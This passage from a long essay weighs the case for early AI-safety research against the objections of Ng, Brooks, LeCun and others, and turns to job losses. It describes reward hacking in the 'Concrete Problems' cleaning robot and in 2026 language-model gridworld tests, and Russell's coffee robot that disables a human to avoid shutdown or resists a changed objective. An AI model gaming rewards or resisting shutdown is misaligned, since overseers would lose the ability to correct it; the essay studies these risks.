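Hanson also argued that money saved now can pay for more work later, and that if researchers warn the public for decades before there is anything to see, people may have stopped listening by the time the danger is real.

These are strong points. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written before Ng's remark, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted much of the case, although he wanted more work on such risks. He described people as nearsighted about time, because threats are harder to make out the further away they are. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may learn that another risk was more serious, or that she chose the wrong part of the problem. Ordinary AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or later tools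 might have made it easy. So Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

Yet Ord thought some kinds of work were more valuable when done early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it is better to find out before it has gone far. Training is useful for a whole career. An hour spent interesting other people in a problem might produce a hundred hours of their work later. Ord guessed that such efforts could be worth ten times as much if made early. He also allowed for some early technical research, partly to find out whether the risk was credible.

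Ord was less sure about what he called serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If making AI safe needs many discoveries that each depend on the last, hiring a crowd of researchers in the final years won't make up for starting late. Ord didn't know how early such work had to begin, but the examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most.

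People who wanted to start in 2015 also had a direct answer to the Turing story. They wanted to study problems that would affect very broad classes of machine, such as any system that learns by pursuing a reward, rather than write code for a machine of the 2070s. For such a system, tampering with the reward may be easier than earning it, and one could know this without knowing how anyone would build the system. This is a good answer as long as future AI learns from rewards, which was a reasonable guess in 2015.

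Hanson's example has the same weakness from the other side. A monk in the year 1000 knew nothing about nuclear physics, while AI researchers in 2015 had learning programs running on their computers. The dispute is over whether those researchers were more like the monk or like Szilard, and choosing the year 1000 assumes they were like the monk.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that making advanced AI safe takes 15 years and $1 billion, and that people get a clear warning 5 years before such an AI arrives. It arrives either in year 20 or not within 20 years. If it arrives before the work is finished, it does $1 trillion of damage. Work that starts today has a one in ten chance of applying to the kind of system that eventually appears.

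People who start now will finish in year 15, five years before the AI arrives, while those who wait will get their warning in year 15 and have done only a third of the work when it arrives. The expected benefit of starting now is the chance of arrival times the damage times the chance that early work fits. If the chance of arrival within 20 years is 0.1%, the benefit is $100 million, or ten cents for every dollar spent. At 10%, it is $10 billion, or ten dollars for every dollar spent.

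| Change to the assumptions | Benefit of starting now, 0.1% chance of arrival | Benefit of starting now, 10% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Early work is certain to fit | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Damage is a thousand times greater | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Warning comes 15 years ahead | None | None |

The last row shows that the most important assumption is whether the warning leaves enough time for the work. With 15 years of warning, people can wait, start in year 5 and finish just in time, so starting early gains them nothing, whatever the chance of arrival. The same would be true if the work took only 5 years, or if a crash programme could fit 15 years of work into 5, which is why Ord's question about the skyscraper matters. The chance of arrival makes a difference only when the work takes longer than the warning allows, and then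 the hundredfold difference between 0.1% and 10% determines whether an early start is worth the money.

In the row with greater damage, even a 0.1% chance justifies the spending a hundred times over, so a chance of one in 100,000 would be enough to break even. That may make the case for starting now look stronger than it is. Many people reasonably distrust arguments of this form because they can justify spending on almost any catastrophe someone can imagine.

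We can't tell from Ng's "hundreds of years" which column to use, for a reason Hanson explained in his interview. Suppose AI is most likely about two centuries away but will arrive all at once, with no way to tell when. Then there is roughly a 1 in 200 chance of it every year, and Hanson himself called half a per cent next year "pretty high". Over 20 years the chance adds up to about 9.5%, almost exactly the figure in the right-hand column. If AI instead comes through steady progress and takes two centuries give or take 10%, the chance within 20 years is close to zero. Hanson believed something like the second, but someone could agree with him about the two centuries and still be in the column where starting early is worthwhile.

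Cotton-Barratt's chief claim in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) also rests on uncertainty about dates. He argues that because people don't know when they will have to face each risk, they should, other things being equal, prefer to do work earlier and to work on risks that might come early. The example shows why other things may not be equal. If early work has only a one in ten chance of fitting the problem, the same protection takes ten times as much work.

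### What could people work on in 2016?

Ng's most practical objection was that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Sixteen months after the Fusion interview, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five problems that it described as "ready for experimentation today". Three of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain, Ng's old project.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, which is a negative side effect. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, like the water program that disconnected its sensors. The robot also has to tell rubbish from someone's lost phone without asking about every object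 (scalable oversight). While learning, it must not try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration). And what it has learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments on several of its problems that a graduate student could have started right away. One tests whether a program moving a block through a room full of vases learns to avoid them without being told to, with the vases rearranged each time. Another lets a program distort its own view of its surroundings, so researchers can see whether it does the job or only makes the job look done. In a third, a program learns Atari games while seeing its true score only occasionally.

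"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also shows why some obvious solutions fail. Penalising the cleaning robot for every change to the room would lead it to try to stop anyone else from changing things. One could instead compare its effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is not safe for a robot carrying a heavy box.

Ng could have accepted nearly all of this. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation, and they admitted that the problems did little harm in the simple systems of the time. For example, an advertising program with a broken objective might lose a company some revenue until engineers replaced it. But they expected the problems to become more serious as systems grew more capable and acted with less supervision. Researchers could do useful work on these problems without agreeing on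 when superintelligence would arrive.

Some early work on AI safety clearly proved useful. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested training a model to predict the reward from a limited number of human judgements, then using its predictions in training. Companies later trained chatbots in much this way, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Reward hacking has been harder to fix. In 2017 other researchers built the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games that covered several of the same problems. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the games to text and gave them to four language models. In the relevant games, the player collects a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In a boat race game, the player gets points for stepping on arrows around a track. GPT-5-mini kept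 stepping on and off a single arrow instead of going round, and its hidden score averaged about 13 out of a possible 45 or so. A version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before it acts completed its laps and scored 48.

The researchers hadn't told the models what the goal was, which makes some of the failures easier to excuse. When they told another version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from -9 to 22, still far below the best. They then trained smaller models on the games with reinforcement learning, which raised the visible reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The usual remedies didn't help. These are toy games, and the models were not the strongest of 2026. Even a good score can mislead, as when one model appeared to accept being shut down but had misidentified the shutdown square as an object to pick up.

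This result is mixed for the Mars argument. The people who made the games in 2017 had no language models of this kind to test, yet their games exposed a real fault nine years later. So early work can apply to systems that nobody foresaw. But the 2017 work described the fault without finding a reliable fix.

One partial cure would have been very hard to try in 2016 because it needs a model that can follow written instructions, which makes it a fair example of Ord's point about later tools. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training in which researchers explicitly tell a model to cheat so that it is less likely to cheat once they remove the instruction. They tested this on coding problems whose sample answers all involved cheating, and two of the four instructions they tried left a small model better at solving the problems than it had been before training. According to *Neologism Inoculation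 Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the technique in training two of its Claude models, though it gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence for waiting. Their AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including reward hacking. Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after about six hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. The comparison was uneven, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, anyone who had saved their research money in 2016 could now buy much more research with it.

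They couldn't so easily buy the material the agents started from. The agents read existing research before they began, and improved their methods against tests that people had already built. If everyone had waited, there would have been less research and fewer tests. The agents are also least trustworthy where no good test exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain errors that neither people nor machines notice, leaving everyone confident in a system that isn't safe.

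### Would the effort do more good elsewhere?

Nothing so far shows that safety research was the best use of anyone's time in 2015. In the invented example, a 10% chance of arrival made each dollar spent on safety research worth ten. If a dollar spent on retraining workers had been worth twenty, Ng would have been right to prefer retraining.

That comparison changes as more people work on the problem. The first few researchers on a neglected problem can take the most promising questions, leaving less promising ones for the thousandth. One can consistently think that ten people are too few and that ten thousand would be a waste. Even Hanson, who thought AI risk took up far too large a share of serious thinking about the future, didn't want people to ignore it completely. He wanted them to study different futures roughly in proportion to how likely each was, with some extra attention to the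 extreme ones.

The premise also treats the two kinds of work as rivals for the same people and money. They may or may not compete for public attention in that way, but some research serves both. Russell's slides give the example of a program that labels photographs. If its designers count every mistake as equally bad, they have given it the wrong objective, because some wrong labels are harmless and others are deeply insulting. Working out how to tell a machine what people mind would help with that program and perhaps later with a superintelligence.

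Russell added that companies have strong economic reasons to solve such problems. He meant this as grounds for optimism, but it also supports Ng's argument, because work that companies will pay for anyway doesn't need a donor. The case for extra spending is stronger for questions that companies don't have to answer to sell a product, such as whether a machine capable of preventing its own shutdown would allow it. Ng never explained why ten people would be enough to work on such questions and two hundred would be too many.

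## On what grounds did other machine-learning leaders set the worry aside?

Ng set superintelligence aside mainly because he saw no path to it from the methods of his day. Between 2014 and 2019 several other well-known people in AI also dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse, but not always for that reason. Some thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about. Some said that nobody would have a reason to build a machine that wanted power, and that anyone who built a powerful machine would include safeguards. Others objected to the idea of superintelligence itself, or to the way people imagined it.

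An argument from timing gets weaker as the technology improves, while an argument from design, if it is right, would still be reassuring once someone had switched on a superintelligence.

### Bengio, Giannandrea and Socher on the technology of the time

Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, argued almost entirely from timing. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", Musk's phrase. Bengio replied that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe. He said the impressive results came from many years of small advances, some as mundane as having more data and computer power, and he thought some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress.

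Knight then asked about an AI that improves itself until people can no longer control it. Bengio said that learning programs did improve themselves, but very slowly, in specialised ways, and by working through millions of examples, and that they did not reprogram themselves. Bengio, who used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity", added that machines still relied on people to label their data and couldn't read a paragraph and then answer any question about it. He expected that researchers would have to combine deep learning with older work on reasoning and logic.

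These remarks all concern AI as it was in January 2016. When Knight asked whether people should still think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio said "Absolutely", though he was more worried about misuse in the foreseeable future. He did not claim that a self-improving machine was impossible, or that it would be safe.

John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, sounded more dismissive. Rao (2015), in *Meet Google’s artificial intelligence chief*, quoted him calling computers "remarkably dumb" when he was the company's head of machine learning. On 19 September 2017 he told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco that he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse". He added that AI systems weren't nearly as general as a four-year-old child, Huddleston (2017) reported in *Google’s AI Chief Is ‘Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse’*.

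In excerpts from the same talk that Peters (2018) transcribed in *Meet Apple's new SVP for ML and AI (video)*, Giannandrea criticised people who were "unreasonably concerned about the imminent arrival" of AGI and said he saw no evidence that it was close. Someone could agree with this and still worry about AGI in the second half of the century.

Giannandrea also called the leap from today's AI to the ethics of superhuman intelligence "borderline irresponsible". In the rest of the sentence, which Manning printed in *Google's A.I. Chief Claps Back at Elon Musk's A.I. Doomsday Predictions*, he explained that people who don't understand the technology become very concerned and overlook its benefits. So he was objecting to frightening the public, although much of the coverage quoted the phrase alone, which made it sound like a verdict on the whole subject. His objection may have been right, but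 it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. For him, the urgent question was what happens when engineers train systems on biased data, which he called "the real safety question" in MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger*.

Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, set the worry aside for lack of evidence. In *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task* (2018), he wrote that "no credible research today" supported the doomsday scenarios, which he called compelling fictions. He offered no timeline, but he wrote that AI was still in its early days and compared it to a hammer that people can use for good or ill.

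Socher's sentence about research may have been correct in a narrow sense, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had appeared eighteen months earlier, didn't predict a catastrophe. But the absence of supporting research is reassuring only if researchers have looked hard and found nothing, and in January 2018 few people had looked. His article discussed *The Terminator*, "robot uprisings" and the Singularity, the supposed moment when AI starts improving itself beyond human understanding, but not machines with badly chosen goals.

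### Brooks on the limits of machines

Rodney Brooks had more experience than any of these people in putting intelligent machines into the physical world. He had run a large AI laboratory at MIT, and his company iRobot made the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. He was at his next company, Rethink Robotics, when he wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

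Brooks thought the Roomba might have more intention than any other robot in use at the time. It can find its way around after someone moves the furniture, and when it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. Yet it can't tell a person from any other obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist. Brooks argued that deep learning wouldn't fill such gaps, because it sorts inputs into categories without giving a machine wants or an understanding of what the categories mean. He thought a machine malevolent towards people would need to understand the world and human motives, and have hands or other tools with which to outdo us. He considered each of these much harder than getting an aircraft to land on a branch like a bird, which had taken engineers more than a century.

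Brooks's dates had the same weakness as Ng's. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than non-experts, concluded that everyone was guessing, and then told his readers to relax. Kaj Sotala, a co-author of the study, commented that it gave no grounds for confidence in either direction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), quotes Sotala's comment and adds that learning AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI was 250 years away.

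In September 2017 Brooks published a much longer essay on what he called the seven deadly sins of predicting the future of AI (Brooks 2017). He accepted that human-level AI was possible in principle, though people might not be clever enough to build it. He thought the public overestimated current systems because people judge machines as they judge each other. If a woman says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume she knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption without any such knowledge.

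Brooks also distrusted forecasts that extend a curve. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because people stopped wanting more storage once their music fitted. He thought deep learning was an isolated success, thirty years in the making, that nobody had predicted, rather than a point on a curve. This is a good argument against claiming to know that human-level AI will arrive on a certain date, but also against claiming to know that it won't, since nobody would see the next isolated success coming either.

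Some of Brooks's evidence is out of date. He wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. In 2026 the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments devised and tested fixes for faults in other AI models. Brooks had used the example to show how far AI was from improving AI, so it matters to his case that the example no longer holds, even though people had prepared the agents' problems and tests.

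Brooks went further than Bengio or Giannandrea and also attacked the idea of a superintelligence that escapes control. One of his complaints was that people treat it as magic. Isaac Newton, handed an iPhone, could not have guessed that it needed charging and might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold. People who know nothing about how a future AI will work can likewise credit it with any power they like, and nobody can refute them. Brooks was right that "you don't understand how powerful it will be" is not an argument. But ignorance could also have led Newton to underestimate the phone, for example by assuming that it couldn't reach someone on another continent.

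Brooks's most direct attack was on a well-known thought experiment in which an extremely capable machine, whose only goal is to make paper clips, converts everything within reach into them. He answered that nobody could ever build such a program, because anything clever enough to subvert human society would also be clever enough to understand that it was causing problems for the people who had given it the goal.

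But understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A good con artist understands his victims very well. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, had said the danger came from a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. Such a system could know that those people had made a mistake and still pursue the objective it had. Brooks could reply that engineers who knew how to make a machine understand human wishes would surely train it to respect them. That is plausible, but his case would then depend on a prediction about engineers rather than a claim about what machines can be.

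Brooks was more persuasive about the pace of change. He regularly saw factories still running software from 1990, and he expected people to be worrying about physical wiring for decades, which would slow down any machine that wanted to take over the world's metal. Like Hanson, he expected change to be gradual, with grumpy machines appearing first, then belligerent ones, and only later machines that wanted to be rid of us. His other comparison, to horses, is weaker. He pointed out that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are strong and have desires of their own, without any theorems about them. People managed that because they were much cleverer than horses, but a superintelligence would be much cleverer than people.

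In December 2017 Brooks argued that existing AI wasn't especially powerful either. He pointed out that astronauts had reached the Moon without it and that engineers could build swarms of killer drones without it, so anyone who objected to such weapons should try to ban what they do rather than one technology inside them. He also asked those who wanted to control AI research to name one person who would have to behave differently under their rules, and wrote that he had yet to hear an answer. The challenge was fair, but he was talking about the AI of 2017, so the post doesn't address superintelligence.

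He denied the worry most flatly in the edited version of the September essay in MIT Technology Review. There he listed AI with "values different from ours" among fears of "things that are not going to happen", in a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017). By May 2019, according to the blog post *AI has been delayed*, he was predicting that human-level AI would not arrive before 2300.

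### LeCun on what a machine would want

In a Facebook post of February 2016, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and was also a professor at New York University, wrote that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk of one was at least a few decades away. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the post. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reports that he gave much the same estimate for human-level AI in April 2017. Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, answered the 2016 post by saying that he and Bostrom agreed with LeCun about the timing. LeCun's confidence that an apocalypse was unlikely must therefore have rested mostly on other grounds.

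Conn reported that at the NIPS symposium in December 2015 LeCun said AIs "won't have the drives that make humans do bad things to each other", and that he could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. LeCun also didn't want to discuss human-level intelligence because he didn't know what it meant, and he thought human intelligence was much less general than people like to believe.

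LeCun discussed motives again on Quora, probably in the middle of 2016. City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* quotes him as saying that the threat wasn't impossible, "but we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He thought people were misled because the only intelligent beings they had met were other people, some of whom want to dominate. In his view, machines would be violent or jealous only if someone deliberately made them so.

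Yann LeCun set out the full argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They described intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, but said it does not supply the goal. Evolution gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing, because creatures that tried to do so left more descendants. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and cleverness also helped individuals dominate others, so people came to equate intelligence with dominance. AI systems, they argued, did not go through natural selection and so never acquired a survival instinct.

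LeCun and Zador supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador took this as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The examples are good evidence that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance.

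Bostrom would have agreed with most of LeCun and Zador's argument, since he worried about a very intelligent machine with a badly chosen goal. They concluded that even in the worst case robots would "remain under our command". To support that conclusion, they needed to show that a machine without a survival instinct would have no other reason to resist its owners.

### Russell's coffee robot

Russell thought it would have one. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell, Bengio, Zador and others argued about it in the comments, which a reader preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the general name for Russell's earlier point about fetching the coffee, and it covers acquiring resources as well as staying switched on. One commenter, Elliot Olds, argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible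 on the stock market would resist shutdown for the same reason.

Russell expressed the point mathematically as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a program collects rewards and takes actions that lead from one state to another with known probabilities. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell claimed that the best plan always includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to switch the robot off.

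Suppose, for illustration, that the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off on the way. The robot earns 0.99 points on average if it ignores the human, and 1 point if it presses the button first. A robot that maximises points will therefore press the button, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or any feelings about people.

Zador objected that this was the best plan only because Russell had given it no downside, when in fact people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button brings a 5% chance that somebody destroys the robot before it reaches the coffee, the expected reward for pressing is 0.95, and the robot does better to leave the human alone. LeCun proposed putting a safeguard into the objective. If the designers subtract 100 points for harming a person, pressing earns −99, and a robot that maximizes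 its reward will not press the button.

Both changes work in the example, so Russell's result doesn't show that robots will kill people. But Zador also mentioned that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with an impenetrable force field. That plan harms nobody, so it avoids the penalty and earns the full point. No one could then switch the robot off, which Russell said was one of the things he was trying to prevent. If designers added a penalty for force fields, the robot would look for another plan they had forgotten to penalize. Richard Mallah, another participant, said the basic difficulty is that there are too many such exceptions for anyone to write them all into an objective.

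The example also shows why the word "want" can mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the writer Yuval Noah Harari telling an audience at Davos that AI agents can "acquire the will to survive", and questions whether a machine can want anything. Russell's robot would press the button whether or not it can want anything, because 1 is more than 0.99.

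### Could engineers just add brakes?

LeCun said he understood the argument and thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine yet "ridiculously stupid" about its objectives. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would build one without them. By this stage he was relying more on safeguards, of which he listed several, than on the argument that machines would lack drives.

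One argument was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is right for a task with an end, but the task of Olds's stock trader never ends. Another argument was that people could add new terms to the objective whenever they noticed bad behaviour, as societies do with laws and parents do with children. LeCun expected this to be easier with machines, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. It should be easier if the machine doesn't resist the change. But a robot whose only objective is to deliver coffee has the same reason to resist a new objective as to resist being switched off, because it would deliver less coffee in either case.

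LeCun also thought that people could build a second machine solely to stop a dangerous one. In his February 2016 post he called the idea not really serious, but he repeated it on Quora without that qualification and defended it in 2019. He reasoned that, with equal computing power, a specialist would always beat a generalist, much as a virus can kill a person. The virus example does show that intelligence doesn't make anything invulnerable. But people would have to recognise the dangerous machine in time and give the second machine an objective without mistakes of its own.

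Bengio raised a related technical problem with LeCun's suggestion that AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, as the discriminator does in a generative adversarial network. The discriminator learns to tell real examples from fakes made by another program, the generator. Bengio pointed out that if the discriminator stops learning while the generator trains against it, the generator settles on one kind of output that gets past it. An objective set by a fixed system can therefore be a poor guide for another system trained to meet it.

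Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than Russell, asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values. Russell replied that companies did it all the time, citing social media systems that choose posts to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Both men thought the example supported their view, Russell because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system used by billions of people, and LeCun because the company had noticed its mistake and corrected it.

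They were both right about Facebook, and the example is the best evidence in the exchange because it happened. Capable engineers do choose bad objectives, so LeCun was too quick to say that only very stupid people would. Engineers can also correct those objectives, provided the system doesn't resist and the damage in the meantime is bearable. The same condition applies to LeCun's comparisons with early jetliners, which he said lost their wings, and early cars, which he said had no seat belts. Engineers fixed those faults after fatal accidents, a method that works only if enough people survive the first accident to fix its cause.

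LeCun was less consistent about the source of existential threats. He wrote that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such", but in the same thread he had called the occasional failure to control corporations and governments a more immediate existential threat than AI, and nobody designed those institutions to threaten humanity. Russell replied similarly, citing fossil-fuel companies and climate change.

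His best defence in 2019 was that the systems Russell described didn't exist. Engineers trained a program in advance, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective, so it couldn't invent new ways of meeting it. He wrote that nobody had a good design for a machine that could, outside games and simple simulations. This was true of nearly everything in use at the time, but not of the agents that Chen and colleagues ran in 2026, which spent hours looking for ways to raise a score and occasionally cheated.

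Bengio tried to summarise the disagreement. Nobody in the thread disputed that aligning machines with human values was an unsolved problem, and he thought it reasonable to expect a solution without being sure of one. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell wasn't. The figure was Bengio's own guess. He also worried that, as systems became more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time for correction, and he wanted more research. This was compatible with what he had told Knight in 2016 about how slow progress was, but he was now paying more attention to what would happen if progress continued.

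A LessWrong commenter, in *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, and more*, traced the dispute to two ideas of how engineering works. In the commenter's view, LeCun tinkers, fixes problems as they appear and looks for a theory afterwards, while Russell wants a theory he believes in before he builds. LeCun's approach has produced most of the AI that works, but it depends more than Russell's on being able to try again after a failure.

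Russell won the narrower argument that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without a survival instinct, and LeCun's replies about safeguards did not dispute this. But Russell's example doesn't show how often resisting people will be a real machine's best plan, or how many of those cases good engineering will prevent. Nobody in the thread tried to estimate either. The later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* judged that the participants hadn't significantly changed their minds.

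| Speaker and post | Timing | Design | The idea itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, University of Montreal (2016) | Main ground: progress is slow and much is missing | Not argued | Not disputed |
| Giannandrea, Google (2017) | Main ground: no sign that AGI is close | Not argued | Not disputed |
| Socher, Salesforce (2018) | AI is in its early days | Not argued | Main ground: no credible research supports the scenarios |
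| Brooks, roboticist (2014–2019) | Main ground: centuries away | People will adapt machines as they develop | A machine able to subvert society would understand the harm |
| LeCun, Facebook and New York University (2015–2019) | Decades away | Main ground: no drives unless people build them in, and safeguards | Doubts that "human-level" has a clear meaning |

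## Which nearer problems did they name instead?

AI can do harm in two ways. It can make a mistake, as when a program misidentifies a face and the police question the wrong person. It can also work as intended and still hurt someone, as when a machine takes over a worker's job. Better engineering reduces the first kind of harm but tends to increase the second, because a self-driving truck can replace drivers only if it drives well.

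The Mars comparison now stands for concern about both jobs and errors in narrow systems, but Ng himself talked almost entirely about jobs. He feared the effects of AI that worked properly. The warnings about errors came from other people, mainly Giannandrea and Socher, who talked about biased data, and Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who listed more problems.

| Speaker | Nearer problem | Kind of harm |
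|---|---|---|
| Ng, Baidu (2015–2017) | Job losses | Working as intended |
| Dietterich, machine-learning researcher, and Horvitz, Microsoft (2015) | Bugs, cyberattacks, instructions taken too literally, bad handovers between people and machines | Malfunction |
| Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) | Jobs and the distribution of wealth | Working as intended |
| Giannandrea, Google (2017) | Biased training data | Malfunction |
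| Socher, Salesforce (2018) | Biased training data, lack of diversity among researchers | Malfunction |
| François Chollet, Google (2018) | Manipulation through news feeds | Working as intended |

### Truck drivers and farmers

Ng's usual example was the truck driver. In his email to Garling calling fears of killer robots overblown, he wrote that the biggest problem technology had posed for centuries was "the challenge to labor". He said the United States had 3.5 million truck drivers, whose jobs might be affected "if we ever manage to develop self-driving cars". He wanted government and business leaders to have a serious conversation about it.

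Ng's warning about job losses from driverless trucks was conditional. Nobody was running these trucks commercially on public roads in 2015, so he was asking leaders to prepare for something that hadn't happened yet, much as people worried about superintelligence were. He would have said he could see how to build the truck, and he had good grounds for that because Baidu was working on self-driving cars, but the job losses were still a forecast.

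Ng was concerned about the transition between old jobs and new ones, though he didn't expect work to disappear for good. In a March 2016 interview for strategy+business' *An Advocate of Deep Learning*, he said that new technology generally creates new, meaningful roles for people and would probably do so again. *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job* (McMillan, 2015) reported his comparison with farming. The share of Americans working on farms took about 200 years to fall from 90% to about 2%, and Ng expected the change brought by AI to come much faster.

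The farming figures work out at less than half a percentage point a year, or about 13 points in a thirty-year generation. At that pace, many farmers could stay on the land until they retired while their children trained for something else. *WSJ CIO Dinner on AI*, an attendee's notes on a February 2017 dinner, records this argument under Ng's name, although the notes are rough and sometimes merge speakers' remarks. If self-driving trucks took over in five years, a 45-year-old driver would have to learn a new occupation mid-career. Ng told McMillan's technology readers little about how to do that, except that the education system had "historically found it very difficult" to retrain workers.

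Besides truck drivers, Ng mentioned specialists in medical imaging and some roles in agriculture to strategy+business. Higginbotham reported that on the same trip to the Structure Data conference, he predicted AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". By 2017 he had a rule of thumb, which he admitted was highly imperfect, that AI could now or soon automate almost anything a typical person can do with less than a second of thought. Ng thought AI could do much of a security guard's job, because a guard watching a bank of screens repeatedly makes such quick judgements about whether anybody looks suspicious. He said the same of call-centre operators.

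He was most specific about radiologists. According to the notes from the dinner, he said radiologists didn't know they were "in the crosshairs of automation" and that anyone then in medical school should choose another specialty. In a video clip he shared that June, he joked that a newly trained radiologist could have a perfectly good five-year career.

### LeCun and the steam engine

"I think the biggest challenge is the challenge of unemployment," Ng said at the NIPS symposium of December 2015. Conn thought he became the event's strongest advocate for dealing with unemployment, though he was not on the panel on near-term issues, according to the list of members in Microsoft's *Symposium*. Not all of Ng's colleagues shared his worry.

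LeCun answered that the world had already recovered from the massive job losses that followed the steam engine. Ng disagreed, as did Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist and co-author of *The Second Machine Age*, a book about digital technology and work. Brynjolfsson granted that technology had always both destroyed and created jobs, but he and Ng thought it was now moving much faster. Brynjolfsson added that nobody could easily predict which technologies would matter most or when.

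History supports LeCun's view of the eventual outcome, but his example is less informative about the people who lose their jobs along the way, which was Ng's point. Ng's reply, however, needed a forecast of how fast AI would spread through the economy, and at the same symposium he had argued that even the best forecasters can't see five years ahead. His case was slightly stronger here than on superintelligence, because he was asking for preparation for a possible fast change and didn't need to know its date. Shanahan and Legg were making the same argument to him about human-level AI.

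Bostrom, though known for his warnings about advanced AI, was optimistic about unemployment. He pointed out that aristocrats, children and retired people had always gone without jobs and found plenty to do. Other panelists worried about the psychological harm of unemployment, which government payments wouldn't remove.

### What became of the truck drivers and radiologists

In March 2016 Ng hoped self-driving cars would be on sale in about three years and in mass production in five, though he called this a best guess and said such dates were hard to predict. Driverless trucks took much longer. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, described the industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects. The American company Aurora did not run the first completely driverless truck on a public road until 2025, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready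 to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*. Weeks later the truck's manufacturer pushed for a human observer to sit behind the wheel because the truck still contained prototype parts.

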